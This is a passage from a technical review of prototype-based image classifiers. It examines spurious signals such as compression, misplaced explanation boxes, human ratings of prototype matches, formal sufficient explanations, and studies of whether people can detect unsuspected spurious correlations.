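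Some of the matches were absurd, but others paired things that look alike. When the network identified a least auklet, a small seabird, the most important match was between the bird's eye and a headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. Both are round and shiny. The network also matched blue birds with blue cars and red birds with red cars. Baniecki and Biecek chose the closest car part for each prototype, so some visible resemblance is to be expected.

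The experiment therefore shows that a network's accuracy is weak evidence that its prototypes are good reasons for its answers. It doesn't show that the matches are arbitrary. Anyone shown a headlight as the match for a bird's eye would be suspicious. But with the original prototypes, every match pairs one part of a bird with another, so it looks reasonable whatever the network is responding to, and people tend to accept explanations that look reasonable.

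Baniecki and Biecek also tested a safeguard in PIP-Net, which is meant to abstain when an image is unlike anything it has learned. They trained PIP-Nets on images of skin lesions and on X-rays of bones, then tested them on photographs of birds. On average, the networks treated about 65% of the birds as familiar, and they never abstained. Baniecki and Biecek could not reproduce the better results PIP-Net's designers reported.

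One possible reason is PIP-Net's softmax, which pushes each region towards a single prototype. A feather might therefore match a skin prototype strongly only because the other prototypes fit it even less well. Whatever the cause, these networks treated parts of pictures without skin as evidence about moles.

In a further experiment, Baniecki and Biecek showed that someone who controls a network's training can make the network respond to a trigger that its explanations do not reveal.

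### Compression as a spurious signal

Most of these failures had to be caused deliberately. Hospital photographs do not contain noise that an attacker has calculated for a particular network, and an honest developer would not replace birds with cars. Ordinary classifiers are also vulnerable to calculated noise, and Hoffmann and colleagues call that part of their results "not overly surprising". The manipulations show that nothing in the design guarantees meaningful matches, but they don't measure how often an honestly trained network produces misleading ones.

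The objection does not apply to Hoffmann and colleagues' other experiment, which used only ordinary JPEG compression. They randomly chose 100 of the 200 bird species and compressed all their images to 20% quality, which leaves artefacts that are hard to notice. Images of the other 100 species were left unchanged. They then trained the network in the usual way, without trying to mislead it. A similar pattern could arise by accident if, for example, one clinic supplied most of the malignant images and saved its files with stronger compression.

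The networks learned to use the compression. This table shows their accuracy when the test images had the same pattern of compression as the training images, and when none of the test images had the added compression:

| Feature extractor | Same pattern as in training | No added compression |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

The averages understate the problem because the entire loss comes from half of the species. The other half have identical images in both tests. If ResNet-18 was about equally accurate on both halves to begin with, its accuracy on the species with compressed images fell from about 80% to about 9%.

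The explanations did not reveal this. When a photograph was compressed, the network matched prototypes to regions that a person would also find similar. Without compression, the similarity scores dropped sharply, although the two versions look almost the same. In the examples that Hoffmann and colleagues examined in detail, different prototypes also scored highest. The network's original scores had mostly depended on something other than what makes the regions look similar to a person.

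*This looks more like that* (2021) describes the natural expectation that if ProtoPNet has learned an artefact, at least one prototype of the affected class must reflect it. That may well be true here, because projection copies each prototype from a training image of its own class, and every training image of the affected species was compressed. The artefact is therefore in the pictures the user sees, but the user is unlikely to notice it or guess that it matters.

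The coloured patches in the ISIC archive are an easier case because a box can enclose them. Compression affects the whole photograph, so no box can separate it from the bird. Hoffmann and colleagues suspect that noise in magnetic resonance and ultrasound images could have the same effect, and they also mention differences in lighting, equipment and zoom. The colour tint in Delzer and Bender's tissue samples is a signal of this kind.

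Randomly compressing images during training made the similarity scores much more stable, although it did not eliminate the problem. Each training image had a 50% chance of being compressed, whatever its species, so compression no longer predicted the species.

| Feature extractor | Half the species compressed in the test | No added compression |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 74.7% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 76.6% | 77.7% |
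| VGG-19 | 74.6% | 76.3% |

Hoffmann and colleagues write that their countermeasures reduce accuracy. Accuracy on the partly compressed test images fell by 5.5 to 6.5 percentage points, but much of this loss was probably an unfair advantage, since the networks had been able to use compression to rule out half of the species. On images without added compression, the networks were at most 1.9 points less accurate than ProtoPNets trained on the original photographs. Randomising compression therefore seems to sacrifice little useful accuracy, but developers have to suspect that compression is a problem before they can do it.

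This experiment only partly answers the objection about deliberate manipulation. Hoffmann and colleagues planted the correlation and made it perfect, so their results show that ordinary training can produce the problem, but not how common it is. Estimating that would require examining networks nobody has interfered with.

### Whether the box is in the right place

A display can also mislead by marking the wrong part of an image. ProtoPNet places its boxes by enlarging its grid of similarities, even though a vector in the grid may depend on the whole image.

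In *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues tested the display by covering pixels. They used ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree and branches on whether each one is present. If the display marks the right pixels, covering them should greatly reduce the similarity score. The researchers covered up to 2% of the image in steps, starting with the pixels the display ranked most important. They averaged the remaining similarity over the steps and expressed it on a scale where 200 means that covering the pixels had no effect.

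For ProtoTree's bird prototypes, the result was 196, compared with 153 for Prototype Relevance Propagation (PRP), a version of LRP for prototype networks. The pixels ProtoTree marked had almost nothing to do with the match. For a ProtoPNet trained on photographs of cars, the enlarged grid scored 91 and PRP scored 61, so ProtoPNet's display was better than ProtoTree's but still missed important pixels.

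These errors can make a network appear to rely on a spurious signal when it does not. Xu-Darme and colleagues counted a ProtoTree prototype as seeming to show background if less than 5% of its marked area overlapped the bird. With the enlarged grid, 35.4% of the prototypes and 51.9% of the matching regions in test images fell below that threshold. With PRP, 0.5% of each did, including only one prototype. A user of the original display might have concluded that the network was comparing tree branches when it was also using the bird.

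The correction was much smaller for ProtoPNet with ResNet-50, where the share of test regions that seemed to show background fell from 8.8% to 8.0%. Those photographs were cropped closely around the bird, so even a badly placed box would usually have included part of it. Xu-Darme and colleagues also cite *This looks more like that* as evidence of the opposite error, in which an imprecise display hides an artefact that the network uses.

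Even a box around the most important region may leave out something that matters. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, call this spatial misalignment and define it as

Δ = max ‖sim(*p*, *f*(*x*)) − sim(*p*, *f*(*x̄*))‖,

where sim(*p*, *f*(*x*)) is the grid of similarities between prototype *p* and image *x*, and *x̄* can be any copy of the image altered only outside the marked region. If Δ is 0, nothing outside the region affects the match.

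Sacha and colleagues could not test every alteration, so they searched for changes outside the box that would weaken the best-matching prototype as much as possible. They also developed a remedy with two parts. The first runs each training image through the network again with everything outside the marked region hidden, and penalises the network if the similarities change. The second covers random rectangles of the training images with grey or noise. The table shows the effect of the search on four networks, first with ordinary training and then with the most successful version of the remedy.

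| Network | Fall in similarity | Change in the box's location |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% → 1.7% | 24.0% → 8.5% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% → 1.7% | 27.7% → 20.7% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% → 8.4% | 31.8% → 30.0% |
| TesNet | 3.4% → 0.1% | 16.0% → 9.0% |

TesNet, another relative of ProtoPNet, was the least affected by changes outside the box. Sacha and colleagues attribute this to its similarity measure, which depends on how far a region's vector points in the direction of the prototype instead of on the distance between them. With VGG16, a feature extractor whose vectors draw on a smaller part of the image, ProtoPNet's similarity fell by only 7.0% even without the remedy.

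The remedy did not reduce accuracy on unaltered photographs for any of the four networks, which makes it much more attractive than adversarial training. Its main drawback is that the second pass lengthens training by about 40%.

Sacha and colleagues searched for harmful changes, so their figures don't measure how much the surroundings contribute in an ordinary photograph. It is still a concern that the surroundings might contribute in the ISIC images. If a box encloses a mole and a coloured patch lies just outside the box, the patch could be responsible for part of the similarity, but the doctor would see only one mole matched with another.

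*ProtoMask* (Meinert, Schlinge and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by using software to divide the photograph into segments, such as a bird's head or a branch, and cut out a rectangle around each one. The network processes each rectangle separately, so a prototype's match can depend only on what is inside one rectangle. MedicalPatchNet, the chest X-ray classifier described earlier, imposes the same limit with a fixed grid of squares.

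With the better of two segmentation programs, ProtoMask classified 73.0% of the birds correctly, compared with 68.6% for ProtoPNet and 74.4% for PIP-Net under the same training conditions. It was the most accurate of the networks on dogs, but less accurate than PIP-Net and ProtoPNet on cars. The areas ProtoMask marked covered 42.6% of the bird on average, compared with 10.1% for ProtoPNet and 5.0% for PIP-Net.

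ProtoMask's prototypes are vague. Their consistency in marking the same body part was only 6.1%, compared with 47.1% for ProtoPNet. The segmentation software often divides two photographs of the same species differently, so the network mostly learned large segments, and several prototypes often showed nearly the same area. A user knows the match came from inside the rectangle, but if the rectangle contains most of a bird, they still have to guess which feature caused the match.

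This design looks promising for the coloured patches. Segmentation software might well give a patch its own rectangle, and a prototype based on that rectangle would show little else. Nobody seems to have tried this on the ISIC images. The design would not help with compression, because every rectangle cut from a compressed photograph is compressed too.

### Asking people about the matches

The most direct test of the premise is to show people the matches from ordinarily trained networks. *HIVE* (2021) asked participants to rate how similar each prototype was to the region it matched, and found that their ratings differed from the similarity scores of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree.

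Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, object that such ratings are unreliable when people interpret the scale differently. They also object to the rectangles, which can include parts of the bird even when the network's similarity is highest in the background. In their own study, they outlined the area of highest similarity and asked online workers which of two matches had marked regions that were closer in concept. Workers could also answer "both" or "none".

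In a separate task, workers judged the prototypes on their own. A good prototype had to mark parts that help identify the object and nothing else. The results combine photographs of birds, cars, and cats and dogs with their wild relatives:

| Network | Prototypes judged good | Matches judged similar |
|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% |
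| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% |

No network reached 50% for its matches, although nobody had tampered with the images or the prototypes. An auditor who looked through ProtoTree's prototypes before using it would approve of nine out of ten, but people saw a resemblance only about a third of the time when the network matched those prototypes to new images.

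The second column probably makes the networks look somewhat worse than they are. The instructions asked workers to pick the closer of two matches, so a worker who found both similar may have chosen only one. Some outlines may also have been misplaced, because Davoodi and colleagues drew them from the networks' own similarity maps, and the deletion tests by Xu-Darme and colleagues suggest that ProtoTree's maps are especially inaccurate. Workers may then have compared parts of the image that the network did not. That fault would lie in the display rather than in how the network measures similarity, but either fault would mislead a doctor who relied on the display.

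Studies like this take time, so some researchers use automatic measures instead. Kim and Ha considered human judgements infeasible for their Engram Memory Network, so they used LPIPS and DISTS, two formulas designed to approximate how similar images look to people. Averaged over five datasets, the network's examples scored 17% better than those of the best competing method. This is evidence that the examples look more like the input, but the network could still have selected them for a feature that people can't see.

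## Whether the prototypes shown are enough to fix the decision

The matches on a scoring sheet may be accurate and look sensible but still be only part of the calculation. A ProtoPNet for 200 bird species has 2,000 prototypes (stored vectors, usually from parts of training images), which is too many to read through. The display therefore shows a fixed number of the best matches, but the others still count towards the class scores. If the omitted matches could have changed the decision, the similarities shown do not account for it.

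*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with an invented classifier for two penguin species. Like ProtoPNet, the classifier scores each class with a weighted sum of its prototypes' highest similarities, called activations.

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
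| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

The first image scores 47 for "emperor" and 115 for "royal", so the classifier labels it a royal penguin. The second scores 137 for "emperor" and 115 for "royal", so the classifier labels it an emperor. If the display shows only the best match, it shows the same thing for both images, a royal penguin's beak with an activation of 8.

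### Sufficient explanations

An explanation of a decision is sufficient if any case that fits the facts it states must get the same class. The beak alone is not sufficient, because the second image has the same best match but a different class.

Researchers in formal explainable AI, who look for explanations with mathematical guarantees, call these abductive explanations. Each one is usually a set of pixels, and any image containing those exact pixels must get the same class. These explanations are very slow to compute for large networks, and a list of pixels means little to most people. Soria and colleagues instead use facts about similarities in latent space, and call the result an abductive latent explanation.

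Their method starts from the fact that every prototype missing from a list of best matches must have an activation no higher than the lowest one on the list. ProtoPNet's similarities are also never negative, so each missing activation lies between 0 and that lowest value.

Suppose each prototype adds its activation only to its own class's score, and the explanation lists prototypes from the highest activation down. Class A has two prototypes, with activations of 3 and 2, and class B has two that are not listed. If the explanation lists only the 3, A scores at least 3, but B's prototypes could each have an activation as high as 3, so B could score up to 6 and might win. If it lists both the 3 and the 2, A scores 5. B's prototypes can then have activations of at most 2 each, so B scores at most 4 and A must win.

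Real networks have more complicated weights, but the check is similar. For a predicted class *c* and a rival *k*, the difference between the scores is

score(*k*) − score(*c*) = Σⱼ (*w*ⱼₖ − *w*ⱼ꜀) *a*ⱼ,

where *a*ⱼ is the activation of prototype *j*, and *w*ⱼₖ and *w*ⱼ꜀ are its weights for the two classes. (Any constant terms are added separately.) The algorithm gives each unreported activation its highest possible value if that prototype favours *k*, and its lowest if it favours *c*. If *c* still leads, *k* cannot win. The algorithm keeps adding the next-best match to the explanation until it has ruled out every rival.

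For the first penguin, two prototypes are enough to fix the decision. Once the explanation includes the royal's beak at 8 and the emperor's neck at 3, no other activation can exceed 3. Even in the worst case, "royal" scores 95 and "emperor" 81. A sufficient explanation can include evidence for the wrong species, such as the neck here, because showing it limits every activation below it on the list.

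### Using distances to tighten the limits

A list of best matches ignores how far apart the prototypes are, although the network's developers know these distances once training ends. A region close to one prototype must be far from any prototype that is far from the first. The triangle inequality makes this precise. For a region *z* and prototypes *p* and *q*,

|*d*(*z*, *p*) − *d*(*p*, *q*)| ≤ *d*(*z*, *q*) ≤ *d*(*z*, *p*) + *d*(*p*, *q*).

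In ProtoPNet's similarity formula, an activation of 3 corresponds to a distance of about 0.23. Suppose the image in the example with classes A and B has only one region, and both of B's prototypes are at a distance of 1 from A's best-matching prototype. Since the region is about 0.23 from A's prototype, it must be at least 0.77 from each of B's. Their activations can't exceed 0.99, so B scores at most 1.98. Reporting only the activation of 3 is now enough to guarantee that A wins.

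With a 7 × 7 grid, this distance would give no information about the other 48 regions, any of which might closely match B's prototypes. The explanation needs at least one known distance for each region, so its size is the number of region-prototype pairs it includes.

Soria and colleagues' second method combines several distances. Each known distance places the region on a sphere around a prototype, and the method encloses the intersection of these spheres in a smaller sphere. For example, if a region is 5 from each of two prototypes that are 6 apart, it is exactly 4 from the midpoint between them. If a third prototype is 10 from that midpoint and equally far from the other two, the region is between 6 and 14 from it. The triangle inequality with either of the first two prototypes alone gives a wider range of 5.4 to 15.4.

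With either method, the algorithm first adds pairs until it can guarantee the answer. It then tries removing each pair and puts it back if the guarantee fails. Every pair that remains is necessary for the guarantee, though a different selection might be shorter.

### How many prototypes a guarantee takes

Soria and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on each of seven datasets, starting with ten prototypes per class. The table shows the average size of a sufficient explanation, first for explanations that list the best-matching prototypes and then for those made of pairs chosen with the triangle inequality. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-100 has 100 classes.

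| Dataset | Accuracy | Prototypes, correct answers | Prototypes, wrong answers | Pairs, correct answers | Pairs, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98% | 8.8 | – | 6.2 | – |
| Cars | 90% | 12.3 | 140.6 | 992 | 31,634 |
| Birds (CUB-200) | 84% | 217 | 352 | 671 | 98,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 83% | 36.9 | 61.9 | 6.6 | 19.4 |
| Pets | 82% | 67.9 | 122.8 | 749 | 18,130 |
| Flowers | 72% | 194 | 526 | 395 | 974 |
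| CIFAR-100 | 62% | 868 | 941 | 277 | 394 |

The MNIST sample contained no wrong answers. Its figure of 6.2 pairs is puzzling, because the grid has 16 regions and each should need at least one pair.

On every dataset except MNIST, explanations needed more than ten prototypes on average. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of these networks' original explanations, which show a fixed number of best matches, are misleading. This is probably true for birds and CIFAR-100, but correctly classified cars needed an average of 12.3, so many of those decisions may have needed fewer than ten.

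The algorithm considers every combination of activations within the limits, including combinations that real images may never produce. A proof is therefore certain, but a failure to find one doesn't establish that there is an actual image with the same best matches and a different class. The figures show how many prototypes this method needs for a proof, and the true minimum could be smaller.

Schlinge and colleagues' figures imply that only about 14 prototypes affect the score of an average bird class, but a guarantee needs many more because it also has to limit the scores of the 199 other species. A better network can reduce the number needed. In an earlier test on birds, Soria, Chihani and colleagues used a ProtoPNet with 68% accuracy and needed an average of 427 prototypes (*Towards Abductive Latent Explanations*, a workshop paper from October 2025). They say that an explanation of that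 length is not interpretable, and suggest that the network's latent space may not separate the classes clearly.

Using pairs gave shorter explanations on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where each image has a single region, but usually longer ones on larger images. To make the comparison fairer, Soria and colleagues multiply the number of prototypes by the number of regions, which turns 217 prototypes for birds into 10,632 pairs. That may be a reasonable way to compare the algorithms, but a reader would still rather check 217 prototypes than 671 pairs.

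### Wrong answers need longer explanations

Wrong answers needed more prototypes and more pairs on all six datasets where the sample included any. For birds and pets, the pairs method could not guarantee a wrong answer without using every pair in the network: 2,000 prototypes times 49 regions is 98,000. (The paper's text makes the same claim about flowers, but its table gives only 974 pairs out of a possible 16,320.)

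Soria and colleagues suggest that the size of an explanation could indicate how uncertain a network is. This makes sense because a narrow lead over a rival class takes more facts to secure. The gap for cars, 12.3 against 140.6 prototypes, is large enough to be useful, but the gap for CIFAR-100 is only 868 against 941. They report averages, not how well size separates individual right and wrong answers, and they do not test whether size indicates uncertainty better than the winning class's lead does.

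The number of facts in an explanation would be a particularly poor warning of spurious signals. If a coloured patch gives "benign" a large lead, very few facts may be enough to guarantee that the classifier answers "benign", even when the lesion is a cancer.

### Other kinds of prototype network

The distance methods were designed for ProtoPNet, which measures straight-line distance. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, August 2026) adapts them to networks that measure similarity in other ways.

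TesNet uses the angle between two vectors, or more precisely its cosine. Subtracting the cosine from 1 does not give a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, but the angle itself does. If *s* is the similarity between a region and a reported prototype, and *t* is the similarity between that prototype and another one, then the region's similarity to the other prototype lies between

*st* − √(1 − *s*²) √(1 − *t*²) and *st* + √(1 − *s*²) √(1 − *t*²).

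For example, if *s* is 0.9 and *t* is 0.2, the unknown similarity is between −0.25 and 0.61. The formula assumes that all vectors have length 1. The original similarity measure also depends on the length of a region's vector, so Soria and colleagues restrict their method to vectors scaled to length 1.

In a Gaussian network, each prototype has its own spread, and a region counts as close if it is within a few spreads of the centre. The method multiplies by the spread to recover the ordinary distance, applies the sphere method, and converts the result back into a similarity.

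In PIP-Net, the values of all prototypes at one location add up to 1, so the unreported ones can be bounded without geometry. If the reported prototypes account for 0.9 of that total, no other prototype can have more than 0.1 there. Another method for PIP-Net starts by reporting every prototype with a non-zero weight for the predicted class, which fixes that class's score exactly. It then adds prototypes until no other class can reach that score.

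ProtoPool computes a prototype's activation by subtracting its average similarity across the image from its highest similarity. The method finds the largest possible activation by subtracting the lower limit on the average from the upper limit on the highest similarity, and finds the smallest by using the opposite limits.

The next table shows the average number of prototypes in a sufficient explanation, using the method that needed the fewest for each network. It leaves out explanations made of pairs. The TesNet figure for pets is calculated from the reported 4.4% of its 370 prototypes.

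| Network | Flowers | Pets | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 199 | 99 | 314 |
| Gaussian ProtoPNet | 257 | 63 | 95 |
| TesNet | 295 | about 16 | 58 |
| PIP-Net | 103 | 30 | 18 |
| ProtoPool | – | – | 67 |

PIP-Net had the shortest explanations on flowers and birds. *Beyond L2* attributes its short explanations to its sparse, non-negative weights, which is plausible because a prototype with no weight for a rival class can't raise that class's score. The paper says PIP-Net has the shortest explanations on all three datasets, but TesNet's seem to be shorter on pets.

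These figures vary widely between decisions. PIP-Net's average of 18 for birds has a standard deviation of 38, so some decisions must need far more than 18. The averages also vary between experiments. ProtoPNet's average for birds is 314 here and 239 in the 2025 paper, although the two networks were almost equally accurate.

Soria and colleagues recommend comparing networks by relative size, meaning the share of all possible prototypes or pairs that an explanation uses. PIP-Net's explanations from pairs use only 0.1% to 0.2% of the maximum, but for flowers, 0.2% is still 250 pairs. Relative size may be useful to someone designing a network, but the absolute number matters more to a doctor who has to read the explanation.

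Lists of best matches take between 0.03 and 2.1 seconds to compute on average. The distance-based methods are much slower. For ProtoPNet on birds, the triangle inequality took an average of 214 seconds and the sphere method 41 minutes. Both kinds of distance-based method timed out for TesNet and the Gaussian network on birds. A hospital could produce the lists routinely, but it probably couldn't wait for the tighter distance-based explanations on a dataset with many classes.

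### A classifier that shows every vote

Another approach is to design the classifier to use fewer similarities, so that fewer are left out of the explanation. *COMIX* (Sivaprasad, Kangin and colleagues, 2025) first gives a new image the provisional label of the nearest training image. It then selects a few features that are especially informative about that class. For each feature, it finds the training images with the closest values, and each of these votes for its own label to decide the final answer. The user sees the matching regions for all the votes.

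Sivaprasad and colleagues define sufficiency much as Soria and colleagues do, requiring that two images with the same explanation get the same answer. They prove this assuming that every vote agrees with the provisional answer, so the proof does not cover split votes. The display also does not show how the classifier reached the provisional answer, which depends on all the features and determines which ones the user sees.

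### What the guarantee covers

An abductive latent explanation guarantees that this network will give the stated class to any image whose latent vectors satisfy the stated facts. These facts are about distances between vectors, so the guarantee does not cover every image that a person would say has the same features.

In Hoffmann and colleagues' compression experiment, for example, an explanation that is sufficient for a compressed photograph may not apply to the uncompressed version. The network could classify the uncompressed version differently without violating the guarantee.

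Soria and colleagues acknowledge in the workshop paper that their explanations assume the network encodes the image properly, and that important steps in computing the similarities are hidden from the user. In the published version of the main paper, they also list as a limitation that prototypes are not currently linked to human concepts. Names such as "royal's beak" in the penguin example are there to help readers and do not come from the network.

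Prototypes that are guaranteed to fix the decision are not necessarily legitimate evidence for it. In the earlier example of a cancer with a coloured patch beside it, the patch gives "benign" 2.40 points and the ragged border gives "malignant" 1.10. Reporting both similarities fixes the scores completely, so the explanation is sufficient even though the classifier's answer, "benign", is wrong.

The explanation can be sufficient even if it leaves out the border. Suppose the classifier has one malignant prototype and two benign prototypes that each match the patch with a similarity of 2.40. Once the two benign matches are reported, "benign" has 4.80 points and "malignant" can have at most 2.40. The algorithm would stop there, and the doctor would see a proof, based only on the patch, that the network must answer "benign". Removing unsuitable prototypes in advance would help, but Schlinge and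 colleagues found that ProtoPNet's automatic pruning did not consistently remove those that showed background.

Even facts that people easily understand may be poor reasons for a decision. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) look for small sets of named concepts that are enough to preserve a network's answer. They start with a vocabulary of words, use a model trained on images and text to find the corresponding directions in latent space, and erase every concept outside the set. If the answer stays the same, the set counts as sufficient. The concept "harbour" alone was sufficient for some correctly classified ships, as was "forest" for some deer.

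These results are less certain than a proof covering every case, because testing all combinations of hundreds of concepts would take too long. Canizales and colleagues instead assume, with some experimental support, that restoring an erased concept never changes the original answer to a different one. One of their erasure methods also keeps anything in the latent vector that the vocabulary does not describe, so "harbour" may not have been the only information left.

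Their searches also show that one decision can have many sufficient explanations. For photographs of cats that one network classified correctly, one search found an average of 714 sufficient explanations per image, each of which would become insufficient if any concept were removed. So a doctor who sees one sufficient explanation without a coloured patch can't conclude that the classifier ignored the patch, because another explanation of the same decision might include it.

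## Whether people can find a spurious correlation they did not suspect

People can look at a display of prototypes (in this section, training examples or parts of them) and not notice or object to a plainly visible spurious signal. Yet the fourth premise of a prototype check is that people can tell whether the features a classifier uses are legitimate.

How hard it is to find a spurious correlation depends on what the person already suspects. A dermatologist who has read about the coloured patches in the ISIC archive can look for them in the examples and confirm the suspicion, but one who has never heard of them has to notice the patches among everything else the pictures have in common, and then question whether they are relevant to the diagnosis. Many demonstrations of explanation methods only confirm a correlation the researchers already knew about. Han and colleagues knew that word overlap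 was an artefact before they ranked any training sentences, and Bacha and George had planted their red square themselves. Yet the appeal of looking at examples was that nobody would have to name a suspected feature in advance.

It also matters whether the signal is visible. Nobody looking at photographs can discover that a classifier uses JPEG compression if the compression is too slight to see. A person who already suspects this can confirm it by changing the compression of the test images, as Hoffmann and colleagues did.

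### Classifiers with a planted signal

In *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) directly study whether explanations would alert an engineer to a spurious correlation she doesn't suspect. They imagine that she receives a finished classifier for knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the X-rays.

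To test this, the researchers needed classifiers that clearly relied on a known signal. They used X-rays of children's hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of ten dog breeds, and added a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. For the hand X-rays, which the classifier sorts into five age groups, they added the signal to the pre-puberty group.

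They then gave each classifier a spurious score, which is the share of images that switch to the marked class when the signal is added. The score counts only images that lacked the signal and that the classifier had put in another class. If adding a tag to 200 such X-rays moves 180 of them to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues called a classifier "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

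The score measures reliance directly, because only the signal changes. But the thresholds exclude classifiers with intermediate scores, and many real classifiers probably fall in that range. For example, Nauta and colleagues trained a skin-cancer classifier on images with the patches painted over. When they pasted patches beside cancers it had recognised, it still missed at least 39% of them. That classifier would count as neither normal nor spurious. The classifiers in this experiment either depended on the signal almost completely or hardly reacted to it, which should have made the two kinds easier to tell apart.

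### What the explanations showed

Adebayo and colleagues tested heatmaps, concept scores and training point rankings with three measures:

- The known-signal measure compares the spurious classifier's explanation of an image that contains the signal with an ideal explanation, which would point only to the signal.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the two classifiers' explanations of an ordinary image without the signal. If they are very similar, someone who sees only ordinary images gets no warning.
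- The false alarm measure compares the two classifiers' explanations of an image that contains the signal. If they are very similar, the normal classifier will also appear to use it.

For heatmaps, the comparison uses a standard index of visual similarity, on which identical images score 1. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and values above 0.75 as high. These are the ranges for four heatmap methods on the hand X-rays:

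| Measure | Better if | Tag | Blurred background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | High | 0.65 to 0.81 | 0.13 to 0.21 |
| Cause for concern | Low | 0.35 to 0.75 | 0.24 to 0.64 |
| False alarm | Low | 0.51 to 0.68 | 0.47 to 0.51 |

The heatmaps marked the tag fairly well when it was present, but they also tended to mark it for classifiers that ignored it. They mostly missed the blur, though this result is less certain because another table in the paper's appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same known-signal comparison on blur. The cause-for-concern values for the tag are mostly low, but this is less encouraging than it might look because the engineer has no normal classifier to compare with hers. A heatmap also can't mark a tag on an X-ray that doesn't have one.

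To compute a concept score, the user collects images that show a concept, such as X-rays with tags, and a program finds the direction in latent space that separates them from other images. The score measures how sensitive the prediction of a class is to movement in that direction. When Adebayo and colleagues tested for the tag, the stripes and the blur, the scores detected the first two but were less reliable for the blur. When the researchers tested only medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores did not differ significantly between spurious and normal classifiers. The method gave fewer false alarms than heatmaps, but it can't find a concept that nobody has proposed.

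The training point rankings are the closest of the three to a prototype check. Adebayo and colleagues produced them with influence functions. Because influence functions can be unreliable in deep networks, they were calculated for a linear model that imitated the network. The two models' outputs had a correlation of 0.87, so the rankings may not reflect some of the network's behaviour.

For all three signals, including the blur, more of the top-ranked training images contained the signal when the test image did. Someone who already suspected the tag could therefore choose an X-ray with a tag and check whether the top examples also had one.

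### How a same-class measure can mislead

Adebayo and colleagues scored the rankings by how many of the top training images came from the same class as the test image. This measure is close to the identical class test of Hanawa and colleagues, in which a high score counts in a method's favour.

Suppose a pre-puberty X-ray has a tag. For a normal classifier, the ten most influential training images might include seven from the pre-puberty group and three from the next age group, giving a score of 0.7. For a classifier that uses the tag, all ten might be tagged images, which all belong to the pre-puberty group, so the score rises to 1.0. The explanation looks more sensible because the classifier is relying on the tag, and Adebayo and colleagues warn that the measure can give "illusory confidence".

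The score would fall for a tagged X-ray of an older child, because the top examples would come from the wrong group. But test data with the same correlation as the training data contain no such X-ray, just as no cancer in the ISIC archive has a patch beside it.

For ordinary images, the scores of spurious and normal classifiers did not differ significantly. This is weaker evidence against rankings than it may seem, because the score depends only on the class of each example, not on what the picture shows. If every pre-puberty training image has a tag, any example from that group will show one, whichever classifier produced the ranking, and the score doesn't measure whether a person would notice it.

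Someone using a ranking to look for a signal doesn't always need to start with an image that contains it, although Adebayo and colleagues advise doing so. The ranking by Bacha and George led to the red square from a test image without one. The equivalent for the ISIC archive would be a benign lesion that has no patch but is classified as malignant. Such images are easy to find, because the classifier that Nauta and colleagues trained on the original images misclassified nearly half of the benign lesions without patches.

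### A study of 200 participants

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge dog breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned some participants about possible spurious signals but not others. Participants saw the classifier's predictions with a heatmap, concept scores, influential training images or no explanation. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

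| Explanation | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning | Spurious, no warning | Spurious, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

With influential training images, the median was 3 in all four conditions. Without a warning, people who saw these images were less willing to recommend both the spurious classifier and the normal one than people who saw no explanation. The images seem to have made people more cautious without helping them tell the two classifiers apart. Only participants who had received the warning and saw concept scores rejected the spurious classifier, with a median of 2.

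This is the most direct evidence against the fourth premise. Surprisingly, even a warning didn't help people who saw training examples. But the outcome is crude, because a recommendation depends on both what people noticed and how much they minded. Someone who spotted the signal might still have chosen 3. Medians on a five-point scale can also hide differences between groups.

The study also tested only one kind of prototype check, in which participants saw whole training images. People might do better with PCX or a part-prototype network, because both give more guidance about where to look. A study of PIP-Net in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) doesn't settle this, because its instructions explained shortcut learning and then asked people to mark spurious prototypes.

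### Judging whether an answer is right

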